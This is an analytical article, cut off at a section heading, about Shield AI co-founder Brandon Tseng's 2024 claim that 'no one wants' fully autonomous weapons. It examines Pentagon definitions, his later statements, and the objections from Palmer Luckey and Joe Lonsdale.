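# Brandon Tseng's 2024 remark that "no one wants" fully autonomous weapons

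## What did Brandon Tseng say about fully autonomous weapons?

In September 2024 Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the American military drone and software company Shield AI, told a reporter that neither Congress nor anyone else wanted the United States to accept fully autonomous weapons. Most people in the public debate use that phrase to mean weapons in which software, rather than a person, makes the final decision to kill. The technology news site TechCrunch published the remark on 9 October in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine, and the AI Weapon* (MacColl, 2024). At the time, other founders and investors in the American defence industry were publicly arguing that the military should let machines make more of the decisions.

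### Tseng and Shield AI in 2024

Tseng is a mechanical engineer who graduated from the US Naval Academy. He spent about a year as an officer aboard the USS Pearl Harbor and about six more as a Navy SEAL, as he recounted in The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*. His combat service in Afghanistan led him to start Shield AI in 2015 with Andrew Reiter and Ryan Tseng, Brandon's older brother. Ryan, an electrical engineer who had sold a start-up to the chipmaker Qualcomm, was chief executive in 2024, while Brandon was president and chief growth officer.

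Shield AI's core product is Hivemind, software that pilots aircraft without GPS, a communications link or a remote pilot. It builds a model of its surroundings from sensors such as infrared cameras and radar, then plans routes and avoids threats, according to Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*. The company first used Hivemind on the Nova, a small quadcopter that entered buildings ahead of soldiers, and began flying F-16 test aircraft with the software in 2022. In 2021 it bought the V-BAT, a nine-foot surveillance drone that takes off vertically and can fly for 13 hours. S&P Global Market Intelligence put the company's value at $2.7 billion in May 2024, and Shield AI won a $198 million contract from the US Coast Guard that year.

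The V-BAT finds targets for other weapons. Tseng told members of Congress in September 2024 that the drone "provides targets" for strike aircraft, according to the official hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026). Mathews reports that in a test in Ukraine that summer, a V-BAT flew through jamming and spotted a Russian surface-to-air missile system, which the Ukrainians then hit with a rocket. The drone's autonomy was limited to flying and looking for targets.

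### What counts as "fully autonomous"

The Pentagon classifies weapons more by what the operator does than by how sophisticated the software is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any enemy radar it finds would qualify, because the person who launched it chose only the type of target and left the drone to pick the actual ones.

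A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft after a pilot selects the target and launches. The Department of Defense defines a specific group narrowly, so a particular formation of enemy tanks counts but the set of all tanks of a given model does not.

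People outside the Pentagon more often talk about the human's role in a "loop" of finding, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft studies the camera picture and releases a missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Automatic guns that defend a warship against incoming missiles can work this way, because the missiles may come too fast, or too many at once, for a sailor to approve every shot.

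Directive 3000.09 does not define "fully autonomous," and people use the term in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) treats "full autonomy" and "human out of the loop" as other names for the Pentagon's idea of autonomy, and contrasts both with weapons that a human supervises. The Pentagon's glossary, however, includes supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon system. The warship's gun is therefore an autonomous weapon system by the official definition, even when a sailor is ready to switch it off, though few people would call it fully autonomous. International negotiators also have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

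MacColl used the phrase in its most popular sense, for weapons where "the AI itself decides when to kill". Tseng has used nearly the same words for something much milder. He told The War Zone that Hivemind lets aircraft carry out missions "fully autonomously", and gave the example of a Nova searching and mapping a building to gather intelligence, with no pilot, no GPS and no communications. A company can sell drones that fly themselves and oppose weapons that decide when to kill without contradicting itself.

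### The exchange with TechCrunch

MacColl met Tseng at Shield AI's office in Arlington, Virginia. He told her that military AI would bring a new era of deterrence, as the atom bomb and stealth technology had, provided the Pentagon funded it properly.

In discussing the ethics of such weapons, MacColl wrote that Tseng was "firmly opposed to fully autonomous weapons". That is her summary, and the label does not appear in her quotations from him on the subject. Tseng said he had personally had to make the moral decision to use lethal force on the battlefield. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he said, adding that this was Shield AI's standpoint and "also the U.S. military's standpoint".

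MacColl observed that the US military was not buying fully autonomous weapons at the time, although it did not ban companies from developing them. She asked what would happen if the United States changed its position.

"I think it's a crazy hypothetical," Tseng answered. "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that."

"That" most naturally refers to the change MacColl had just raised, in which the United States would give up the position that a human must decide. The article's headline ends with "the AI Weapon 'No One Wants'", so it is about a type of weapon, whereas Tseng was answering a question about national policy. The two are close, since a government would hardly change the policy unless it had some use for the weapon. But finding buyers for the weapon would only test the headline. Testing what Tseng said would require looking for people, especially in Congress, who wanted the American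 position to change.

Tseng's remarks combine claims that need to be judged separately. His moral claim is that a person should make the decision to take a life. He based this on his own experience, and laws or budgets can't refute it, though his phrase "will always be" also makes a forecast that events could prove wrong. His policy claim is that the US military takes the same view, which simplifies its written policy. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define this as a person's approval of each attack.

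Taken literally, Tseng's claim that "no one wants" fully autonomous weapons would be false if even one person wanted them, and at least one well-known investor publicly complained, in the same month as the interview, about rules on when AI may fire. It seems fairer to read Tseng as meaning that nobody with power over the question wanted a change. That is still a strong claim, and it is largely separate from his moral view, so a reader could fully agree with him on the morals and still think he had misjudged Congress.

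His next remark makes it less clear what he meant by "human decision". MacColl asked what he did foresee, and he replied that one person "could command and control a million drones". He compared it to *Ender's Game*, the 1985 novel in which a child directs whole fleets in space. A few days earlier, Tseng (2024) had written in *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee* that one person would soon command thousands. If each of a million drones made a single attack, and the commander took one second to approve each, the approvals would take more than eleven days without sleep. So either most of the drones never attack anything, or one human decision has to cover many attacks. Tseng did not say which he had in mind.

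The War Zone had asked him a similar question in an interview from around the same time, about whether humans were in the loop when weapons were involved. "Absolutely, 100% we have a ground control station," he said, and then described an engineer who briefed about 20 government customers while a team of V-BATs flew itself. That describes a person on the loop, at least for the flying. It does not settle who would approve a strike, because the V-BATs were being used for surveillance, not strikes.

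### The order of events

Five events in the autumn of 2024 bear on what Tseng said and on who was answering whom.

- 16 September: the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing in Santa Clara, California, on how the Pentagon buys technology. Tseng was one of five witnesses from industry.
- About 23 September: MacColl interviewed Tseng in Arlington, a week after the hearing.
- 26 September: Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an early investor in the weapons maker Anduril, spoke at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. The transcript, in the Hudson Institute's *Defense Innovation and the New Cold War* (2024), has him objecting to a "stupid top-down rule" on when AI may fire.
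- 1 October: Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, discussed AI in weapons at Pepperdine University in California.
- 9 October: TechCrunch published the interview, and Shield AI put the full text on its own website. The podcast *Shield AI Unicorn News* (2024) lists the original article under the same date.

Tseng testified before the committee a week before the interview, but little in the record of that hearing supports his confidence about what Congress wanted. No member asked whether software should decide to kill, and Tseng did not raise the question, either aloud or in his written statement. He asked for faster buying and more money, and guessed that the Pentagon was spending no more than $100 million on autonomy. Several members also wanted to go faster. Carlos Gimenez of Florida, talking about fighter jets without pilots, thought that Americans "would welcome our machines fighting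 for us". Sara Jacobs of California came closest to the ethical question when she said that AI in a lethal strike needs something like 100 percent accuracy, which a commercial product does not.

MacColl also quotes Tseng telling the House Armed Services Committee that Ukraine had "been a great laboratory". The committee's record confirms that he used those words, but he was agreeing with the chairman, Mike Rogers of Alabama, who had used the phrase first. MacColl's quotation is accurate but omits Rogers's remark. In the exchange about weapons, she included a shortened version of the prompt, which is a good reason to read Tseng's answer together with it.

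Luckey spoke before Tseng's remark was published, and Lonsdale spoke earlier still, so neither can have been replying to the published interview. MacColl's article mentions a talk that Luckey had given "a few days ago", in which he accused America's adversaries of working through the United Nations to slow the West's use of AI. She does not say where he spoke, but the Pepperdine event fits in date and subject. Luckey appeared there before an audience of 400 and a live stream, according to Pepperdine University's *Palmer Luckey Receives President’s Award for Excellence in Freedom* (2024), eight days before Tseng's remark was published.

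Tseng was probably not replying to them either. His interview seems to have come before both talks, although the article places Luckey's comments directly before Tseng's, so a reader could easily take Tseng's as an answer. Some doubt remains because MacColl dates only a remark about Ukraine to a week after the hearing, and she could have gone back to Tseng later to ask about weapons.

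## Did Tseng or Shield AI take the remark back?

In five interviews between June 2025 and August 2026, neither Brandon Tseng nor his brother Ryan withdrew the "no one wants that" remark, and in two of them Brandon restated the principle behind it at least as firmly as before. People have nonetheless said that Shield AI softened the remark after Palmer Luckey and others objected. Brandon did leave unclear what counts as a human decision, and his wording is loose enough to permit some weapons that many people would call fully autonomous.

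### Statements after the interview

Shield AI reposted the interview under its original headline, including the words "No One Wants", and kept MacColl's sentence describing Tseng as "firmly opposed" to fully autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that the company stood by the remark, because the repost has the same date as the article and Shield AI is unlikely to have heard any objections by then.

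The stronger evidence comes from 2026. In Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, podcast host Bob Safian mentioned critics who say that removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, crosses a moral red line. Tseng replied that the decision to use lethal force is "100% a human decision". He called this the policy of Shield AI, the US Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) and NATO, whereas in 2024 he had mentioned only his company and the US military. He added that even America's adversaries claim to want people to keep that decision, which is about as close as he came to repeating that no one wants fully autonomous weapons.

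Tseng also told Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, that under company policy a human always makes the moral decision to use lethal force. He said that "human in the loop" was "certainly part of the game". "Human in the loop" normally means that a human approves each attack, so it is more specific than anything MacColl quoted from him.

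Neither brother repeated the claim about Congress in any of the five interviews. They may have changed their minds about the politics but not the morals, or the interviewers may not have asked about it.

The other three interviews contain nothing about who should decide to kill. In June 2025 Ryan Tseng described the end state he wanted as "hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal", according to CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. That is a forecast of how widely the military will use AI, and it doesn't specify what the AI will decide. In Booz Allen's *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025), an interview with a consulting firm that partners with Shield AI, Brandon talked about flying, arguing that the United States would need millions of autonomous systems and could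 never train enough pilots for them.

The brothers have made more public statements than the ones covered here. Shield AI's *What We've Been Up To* lists, among other things, an episode of Defense One Radio with Brandon. A softer answer there or elsewhere would change this section's conclusion.

### The softer statement came first

Tseng's mildest language on the subject came more than nine months before the interview. In his December 2023 written statement to senators, *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, Tseng (2023) said that the "weaponization of autonomous systems (and automation of weapons systems) is inevitable". He cited the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and said that Shield AI built its products accordingly, but he did not write that a person must make every lethal decision.

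Tseng's wording therefore became firmer between the Senate statement and the later interview. Without the dates, a reader could easily mistake the Senate statement for a retreat from what he said in the interview.

Tseng also wrote in the statement that the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for Soviet ships and attack them, was "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon". The US military fielded it in the 1980s, so by his account someone in Washington had wanted such a weapon, which is hard to reconcile with "no one wants that". He described the missile with approval, as a technology that people doubted at first and came to trust.

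The obvious way to reconcile the two is to count the launch as the human decision. A crew fired the missile towards waters where they expected to find enemy ships, and it then located the ship by itself. But if Tseng means that a human decision to launch is enough, his principle allows a weapon that he has himself called fully autonomous.

### What "a human decision" can cover

On a strict reading, a person considers each target and approves each attack. On a looser reading, a person sets the force's goals and limits, and the machines work out the rest, possibly including which targets to hit.

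The looser reading resembles what soldiers call "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. It lets subordinates act without asking for new orders. A captain ordered to keep enemy armour from crossing a river before dawn can decide herself which tanks to shoot at and when.

In 2026, immediately after insisting on a human decision, Tseng told Safian that the system would help to execute "what we would call the commander's intent" around that decision. He had used the same phrase with The War Zone in 2024 to describe teams of drones that carried out a mission while reacting to threats and to civilians on the ground, so it was not a new line adopted under pressure. Shield AI also uses the phrase in its marketing. *V-BAT Teams*, an undated product page, offers one person command of whole teams of aircraft "to execute commander's intent"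 and includes the heading "Command Don't Control".

When the captain carries out her commander's intent, she makes lethal decisions herself, such as whether the shape on the far bank is a tank or a bus. If software carries out the same intent, either the software makes those judgments or the commander has to make them beforehand.

In his interview with Newdick, Tseng seemed to be thinking of a commander who judges beforehand. He compared using AI to launching a cruise missile, where a person makes the decision and the AI then helps ensure "that that decision gets fulfilled". The comparison works well for a missile aimed at a building an officer has picked out, but less well for the anti-ship Tomahawk, because the crew that launched it might not know which ship it would hit.

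Tseng came closest to softening his position in 2026, when he told Safian, a few sentences after saying "100% a human decision", that these systems will not make such decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so". In 2024 he had said that it "will always be a human decision". Taken literally, the 2026 sentence leaves room for people to give the decision to a machine. It is probably weak evidence that his position had changed, because he was speaking off the cuff and trying to reassure listeners that weapons would not act on their own. He had just said that his self-driving Tesla would never decide to start flying. Still, an opponent of autonomous weapons would want that condition removed.

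### One commander and a million drones

Tseng's forecast that one person could command a million drones makes the strict reading of his remark hard to defend, because there is a limit to how fast a person can think. He told MacColl that there was no "technological limitation" on how much a single person could command.

As an illustration, if each of a million drones found one target in an hour and one person had to approve every attack, that person would have 3.6 milliseconds for each decision. At ten seconds per target, one person could approve only 360 attacks in the hour, and approving all million would take about 2,800 people working without a break.

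Even ten seconds may be too short for a sound judgment. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may already move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The best defence of Tseng is that a million drones need not carry out a million attacks. Most of them might scout, jam radars or relay signals. For example, L3Harris (2026), the defence company whose aircraft carried Hivemind in a July 2026 test flight, reports that the software used data about electronic threats to send other drones along a safe route without human input. One order can also cover several targets, such as all the vehicles in a convoy.

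The table shows how much each part of this reply helps, using the same assumptions of one target an hour per attacking drone and ten seconds per order.

| Share of the million drones that attack | Targets per hour | Time per target if one person approves each | Targets that each ten-second order must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 3.6 milliseconds | about 2,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 36 milliseconds | about 280 |
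| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.36 seconds | about 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | about 3 |

A slower war would also give the commander more time. If only one drone in 100 attacks, and each of those finds one target a day instead of one an hour, the commander has 8.6 seconds per target and could nearly keep up by working 24 hours a day. So one person can approve each attack by a million-drone force only if almost none of the drones are attacking at any given time.

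Otherwise, all that remains of Tseng's principle is a person giving orders that each cover many targets. Such an order can still be a human decision in a fairly demanding sense. For example, an officer who sees 28 trucks on a screen and orders a strike on them has chosen those trucks. But if the order is to destroy every missile launcher in a province, the officer has chosen only a category, and the software has to identify which objects belong to it. It is hard to see how an officer could have looked at every target in an order that covers 2,800.

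Generals command large armies without approving each shot, and a million drones could have thousands of human supervisors under one commander. That arrangement would satisfy the strict reading, but Tseng doesn't seem to have had it in mind. In his comparison with *Ender's Game*, he said that robots would replace the "actual humans" under the hero's command.

### What Shield AI's products do

Most of what Shield AI calls autonomy is the ability to fly without help. Ryan Tseng gave an example in his talk at CSIS. In 2024 the company sent V-BATs to Ukraine that would use GPS on the ground and switch to another navigation method at 200 feet, where it expected the jamming to start. The jamming began at about two feet, and the first aircraft flew 60 kilometres in the wrong direction before the team recovered it from a sunflower field. Engineers changed the software within 24 hours. By June 2025,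 V-BATs had flown more than 170 missions in the war, all without GPS.

A drone like that leaves the attack to someone else, but Shield AI has since taken steps to arm its V-BAT drone. *MQ-35 V-BAT's Capabilities Grow, Micro Guided Munitions Coming Next Year* (Rogoway, 2025) reported the plans in April 2025. In January 2026 the company signed a contract with the South Korean manufacturer LIG Nex1 to equip the V-BAT with a small guided missile still in development, according to *UMEX 2026* (Majumdar, 2026).

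The missile contract led to a separate dispute over whether customers want an armed V-BAT. Tseng had told Business Insider that requests for one do not come from seasoned forces, which can already direct other weapons onto the targets the drone finds. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, objected that the contract contradicted this "nobody wants this" framing. The objection has some force, but it concerns missiles on a particular drone, not fully autonomous weapons. A person can still control when an armed drone fires, as the crews of remotely piloted Predators did for years.

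The important question about an armed V-BAT is who chooses the target. On its product page, Shield AI describes one V-BAT marking a target with a laser while another delivers "the kill shot", but does not mention a person approving the shot. The page is advertising, so the omission may mean little.

The company's work on one-way attack drones, which destroy a target by crashing into it, makes the question more pressing. In May 2026 Shield AI announced that the Pentagon had chosen Hivemind for LUCAS, one such drone that costs about $35,000. By then it had also shipped hundreds of its AI pilots for attack drones in Ukraine. Brandon Tseng told Newdick that these had raised the hit rate from one drone in ten to ten in ten. His brother gave a more modest figure, 75 percent or higher, for munitions that use Hivemind, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To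 Munitions*.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* quotes Shield AI's promise that the drones would "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", with one operator commanding a swarm. "Decide" could refer only to routes and formations. Newdick reports that human operators keep authority over strikes while Hivemind handles navigation and coordination, and that the operator can redirect the swarm at any time. But LUCAS drones attack by crashing into their targets, so the software that flies them also carries out the attack. Whether the attack is autonomous, and not just the flight, therefore depends on whether a person picked the target.

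The operator's authority also depends on a working communications link. Newdick notes that at the distances LUCAS flies, a human can stay in the loop only through satellite communications, which some of the drones carry and can relay to the rest. Yet Shield AI designs its aircraft for places where links fail. It has announced the X-BAT, an armed, pilotless jet that can operate without communications (Inside Defense, *Shield AI debuts autonomous X-BAT fighter jet*). In *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, Tseng (2026) warned that any system that needs "a human operator maintaining a live video or control link" would fail once China cut communications.

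If a drone finds a new target after losing its link, nobody can approve the attack. The drone can hold off or go on to a target that a person chose before launch, and in either case a human has made the decision in the strict sense. Or it can attack the new target because that target fits the commander's intent, which is what most people mean by a fully autonomous weapon. Neither brother said in any of the five interviews which of these Shield AI's software should do.

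## Why did other defence founders disagree?

Palmer Luckey of Anduril and the investor Joe Lonsdale objected to a general rule against letting software decide when to fire. Luckey thought such a rule could lead to more civilian deaths, and Lonsdale thought it could cause the United States to lose a naval battle. Both spoke before Tseng's remark appeared, but they were talking about the case he left open, in which nobody can approve an attack because communications have failed or events are moving too fast.

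### The landmine comparison

At Pepperdine University in October 2024, Luckey challenged critics who say a robot should never decide who lives and who dies. According to Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’*, he asked where "the moral high ground" was in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank.

Armies have long used weapons that kill without a person approving each attack. A landmine, for example, can blow up a vehicle weeks after the soldier who laid it has left. If engineers added sensors and software that recognised a bus and stopped the mine from detonating, it would be more autonomous and less dangerous to children. Anyone who accepts the ordinary mine but objects to the smart one seems more concerned about the use of a computer than about children's safety.

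This is a good argument against banning AI from weapons altogether, but a much weaker one for fully autonomous weapons, because it compares them with one of the least discriminating weapons there is. The alternative to an autonomous drone is often a drone whose operator can see the bus on a screen. Unlike a mine, a drone can also search a whole district, so it can mistakenly attack people who never went near a minefield.

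Luckey's comparison also has little force against people who reject ordinary mines, as many governments do. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans "victim-activated" anti-personnel mines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. These go off when the victim steps on or comes near them. When Australia ratified the treaty, it declared its understanding that the ban does not cover "command detonated munitions", which a person sets off deliberately, according to the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. On that understanding, the treaty draws its line close to Tseng's, because it bans mines set off by their victims but not explosives that a soldier decides to set off.

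This objection only partly applies to Luckey's example, because the treaty covers only mines designed to be set off by people. A mine meant for tanks is usually an anti-vehicle mine, which the treaty allows, so many countries that gave up anti-personnel mines can still lay the kind he describes.

### Did the United States join the mine ban?

In her article, MacColl objected that Luckey had not mentioned the ban on anti-personnel mines. She wrongly counted the United States among the "over 160 nations" that had agreed to it "in the vast majority of places". The United States has never joined the treaty, known as the Ottawa Convention. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of the Convention* lists it among 33 states outside the treaty, along with China, India, Pakistan, Russia and South Korea. CNA's *The Work of the Mine Ban Treaty Is Unfinished* (2024), published eight months before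 the interview appeared, counted 164 parties, not including the United States.

MacColl was probably thinking of an American policy from June 2022, when President Biden barred the use of anti-personnel mines except to defend South Korea on the Korean peninsula (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). "The vast majority of places" describes that policy well, whereas the treaty bans the mines everywhere.

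A president can drop a policy much more easily than a treaty, and this policy did not last. The Biden administration itself later agreed to send Ukraine two batches of mines, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. In December 2025 the Department of War (2025) announced in a memorandum that President Trump had rescinded the policy. The interim rules that replaced it set no geographic limits.

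The correction helps Luckey's argument. MacColl's reply would have been strong if his own country had renounced the weapon by treaty, but it had only restricted its use and has since loosened the restriction. Even so, the Pentagon's main safeguard for mines is a timer, not a better way to choose targets. Under the 2025 rules, every mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days, but it could still blow up a bus on the second day. The Department of War also told the services they could buy systems that troops switch on when a threat appears and off when it passes, which would bring a person back into the decision.

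### Bigger bombs when signals fail

Luckey also argued that a ban on AI would force the West to use "larger bombs with more collateral damage". The operator of a remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to see the target and steer. If the enemy jams the link, an army may have to destroy the target with a less accurate weapon that carries more explosive to compensate. A drone that can steer itself despite the jamming could use a smaller charge and kill fewer bystanders.

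Tseng would probably accept almost all of this, because flying through jamming is Shield AI's main selling point. But a drone can fly and aim by itself without choosing its target. *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* (Albergotti, 2025) describes drones that a person flies remotely until someone identifies a target. The drone then switches to autonomous mode and finishes the attack even if the enemy jams it. This offers the precision Luckey wants while a person still picks the target.

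Luckey's argument supports full autonomy only when the jamming starts before anyone has found the target. Even then, he considers only a precise robot and a big bomb, and leaves out the option of not attacking. Holding back could be very harmful if the drone has found a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city, but it would often do less harm than using either weapon.

### The United Nations and the risk of a one-sided ban

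Luckey also claimed that America's adversaries were waging "a shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of their weapons. In the remarks Gizmodo reported, he named no country and gave no evidence. Some governments may well support restrictions for selfish reasons, but that would not make the restrictions wrong. The UN secretary-general, who is not an adversary of the West, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", according to CBS News.

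At the same event, Luckey called himself "a propagandist" and said he would "twist the truth" to win people over. He also said he was planning to list Anduril on the stock market, as Asatryan (2024) reported in *Palmer Luckey Opens the President’s Speaker Series*. These are good reasons to check his factual claims, but they don't affect whether his reasoning about landmines is valid.

A more serious worry is that a ban would bind only the countries that keep their promises. The history of the mine treaty gives this some support. Russia and China never joined, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they could no longer risk staying in. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, and Ukraine has suspended the treaty, according to Verdragenbank. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed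 or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

Most members have stayed, however. The UN human rights office still counted 162 parties in June 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026). A one-sided treaty is a problem for people who want a treaty, but Tseng was talking about the US military's own position, which does not depend on a treaty.

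### Luckey in 2025 and 2026

Luckey kept to his position and made it more explicit. When an interviewer asked about autonomy after his April 2025 TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, he said, "I love killer robots." But he made the milder proposal that people judge weapons case by case, asking whether each use was ethical and whether someone was taking responsibility for it. He objected to ruling out "an entire category of technology" in advance.

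He also pointed out that the US military had used such weapons for decades. Anti-radiation missiles seek out enemy radars, the Aegis system on American destroyers can fire on targets by itself, and automatic guns protect ships from incoming missiles. These examples count heavily against a literal reading of "no one wants that". But these weapons mostly attack things with a distinctive signal or flight path, so they are weaker evidence that anyone wants software to pick out people in a town.

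Luckey told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human operator intervene. This puts a person on the loop, with less control than if they had to approve each attack. But a remote kill switch may not work if the enemy has jammed the drone, which is the situation Luckey uses to justify autonomy.

Palmer Luckey rejected Tseng's principle most directly on Fox News Sunday in 2025. He said that decisions about life and death were "too morally fraught" not to use the best technology available, even if that meant no longer being able to say that a robot never decides who dies. Thubron quotes the remarks in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. The argument is powerful if the machines do kill fewer of the wrong people, but it won't persuade someone who thinks we owe it to the dead to have a person make the decision. Tseng's appeal to his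 own experience of using lethal force suggests he may hold this view.

In May 2026 the interviewer Peter Robinson read Luckey a warning from the late Henry Kissinger that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes on both sides interact. Luckey replied that the software in a fighter is nothing like a chatbot and that engineers can make it respond exactly the same way every time (Hoover Institution, 2026). This only partly answers Kissinger, because an air force that can predict its own aircraft perfectly still does not know how the enemy's will behave.

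Luckey told the audience, "Don't trust me," describing himself as the man making billions of dollars, and advised people to ask the soldiers who would use the weapons. Robinson put Anduril's expected revenue for 2026 at about $4.3 billion and its value at around $60 billion.

### Lonsdale's dial

Lonsdale, who co-founded the defence company Epirus and invested early in Anduril, also stood to gain if the military bought more autonomous weapons. At the Hudson Institute he said that asking whether AI may decide to shoot "misses the entire context". He proposed having developers of strategy games such as *StarCraft* simulate a battle with China involving 6,000 small, armed, autonomous vessels alongside larger warships.

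In the first run, someone has to press a button every time one of the boats fires, while the enemy has no such rule. In later runs, the designers "turn the dial further", until the boats may fire at will in certain positions. Lonsdale expected officials who watched to find their assumptions wrong and see that a simple rule, written by someone who had never played, could "destroy us in the battle".

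Lonsdale is right that human control comes in degrees, since a single order can cover one target or thousands. But legislatures can limit things that come in degrees, as they do with driving speed. Congress could accept everything he said about autonomy being a dial and still ban the highest levels of autonomy.

Human control is also more feasible in his example than it sounds. If each boat fires once and each approval takes ten seconds, one officer would need almost 17 hours to approve all 6,000 shots. A hundred officers would need ten minutes, and 1,000 would need one minute. Luckey puts an aircraft carrier's crew at 5,000, so the navy could probably find the people. Keeping thousands of radio links open while the enemy jams them is harder, and at close range even a minute may be too long.

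Lonsdale reported no results from such a simulation, and they would depend heavily on what the designers put in it. If the sea contains only warships, letting the boats fire at will kills no civilians, but if it also contains fishing boats and ferries, every setting of the dial kills some. Luckey told Robinson that he would bet his life on software not mistaking a Chinese destroyer for a fishing boat, because the two differ in heat, outline, radio emissions and wake. The small armed boats in Lonsdale's battle, which number in the thousands, would be much harder to tell apart from fishing boats.

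Speed makes errors more damaging. Albergotti contrasts a weapon with a 90 percent chance of hitting its intended target with one that has a 99.9999 percent chance. Over 6,000 shots, about 600 would miss at the lower figure and almost certainly none at the higher. A sailor who fires on the wrong boat may realise it and warn the others, but software that responds the same way every time, which Luckey presented as a virtue, can make the same mistake on every boat in the fleet before anyone notices. It is also unclear how leaders would stop the fighting. A speaker on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez asked how anyone could control escalation, or end a war, "happening at superhuman speeds".

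Lawmakers can address part of the speed problem by making an exception for defence. A House bill on human control of weapons exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. An incoming missile has nobody aboard and may leave only seconds to respond, so automatic fire saves lives and raises few moral concerns. A similar exception could let software fire on uncrewed attacking boats while a person approves any shot at a crewed ship. Lonsdale might call that another setting on the dial, but Tseng could accept it too if the software could reliably tell whether anyone was aboard.

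### Trae Stephens on human judgment

Trae Stephens, who co-founded Anduril with Luckey, spoke differently from him. In February 2023, Stephens discussed the company's first explosive weapon, a version of its Altius drone, with the journalist Kara Swisher. When she asked whether a person, not the AI, decided on a strike, he said, "Yeah, absolutely," according to Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023). He added, "You want a human in the loop on these decisions."

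Swisher suggested that AI might be a little better than people, who can reach wildly different decisions from almost no information. Luckey would presumably have agreed and concluded that the machine should decide. Stephens answered that people want someone to be responsible, and that it is unclear whom to blame when a machine makes a mistake. He wondered whether it would be the manufacturer. His company had its own reason to prefer a human in the loop, because the operator would then take the blame for a bad strike.

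Luckey also insists that someone be responsible, but he seems content for that to be the people who choose to use the weapon. Stephens wanted a responsible person "in the loop for all decisions that could involve lethality", which is much closer to Tseng's view. His example of ethical warfare was the strike that killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in Kabul. The missile carried no explosive and, he said, injured nobody else. People chose that target, which shows that a strike can be very precise without software making the decision.

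CBS News reported that by 2025 Anduril was making machines that could identify, select and eliminate a target without an operator. This does not show that Stephens had changed his mind, since a customer can still choose to keep an operator involved.

Tseng's principle also suited his business. Shield AI reached a valuation of $5.6 billion and has sold surveillance drones to Romania, Indonesia and Japan, according to Fortune (2025). He told MacColl that he wanted to put "a million AI pilots in customers' hands". A promise that people will make the lethal decisions may reassure such customers, and a company that mainly sells software for flying loses little business by making it.

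### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon had a similar disagreement with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude AI models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios traces the tension to the military's use of AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the two sides were still at odds over the restrictions in March, according to CSET's *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026). The dispute counts against Tseng's claim, because if the Pentagon had no interest in fully autonomous weapons, it would have given up little by accepting the limit on them. But it does not prove that the Pentagon wanted them, since a military may object to any supplier deciding how it can use what it buys.

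## Was he right about Congress and the US military?

Brandon Tseng was partly right. In September 2024, Pentagon policy called for human judgment in the use of force, and Congress showed little sign of wanting to change that. But he was wrong to present the policy as a rule that a person always makes the decision to kill. The Pentagon could already approve weapons that pick their own targets, and Congress had not banned them. In 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its policy, while members of both parties tried to write human oversight into law.

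### What Directive 3000.09 requires

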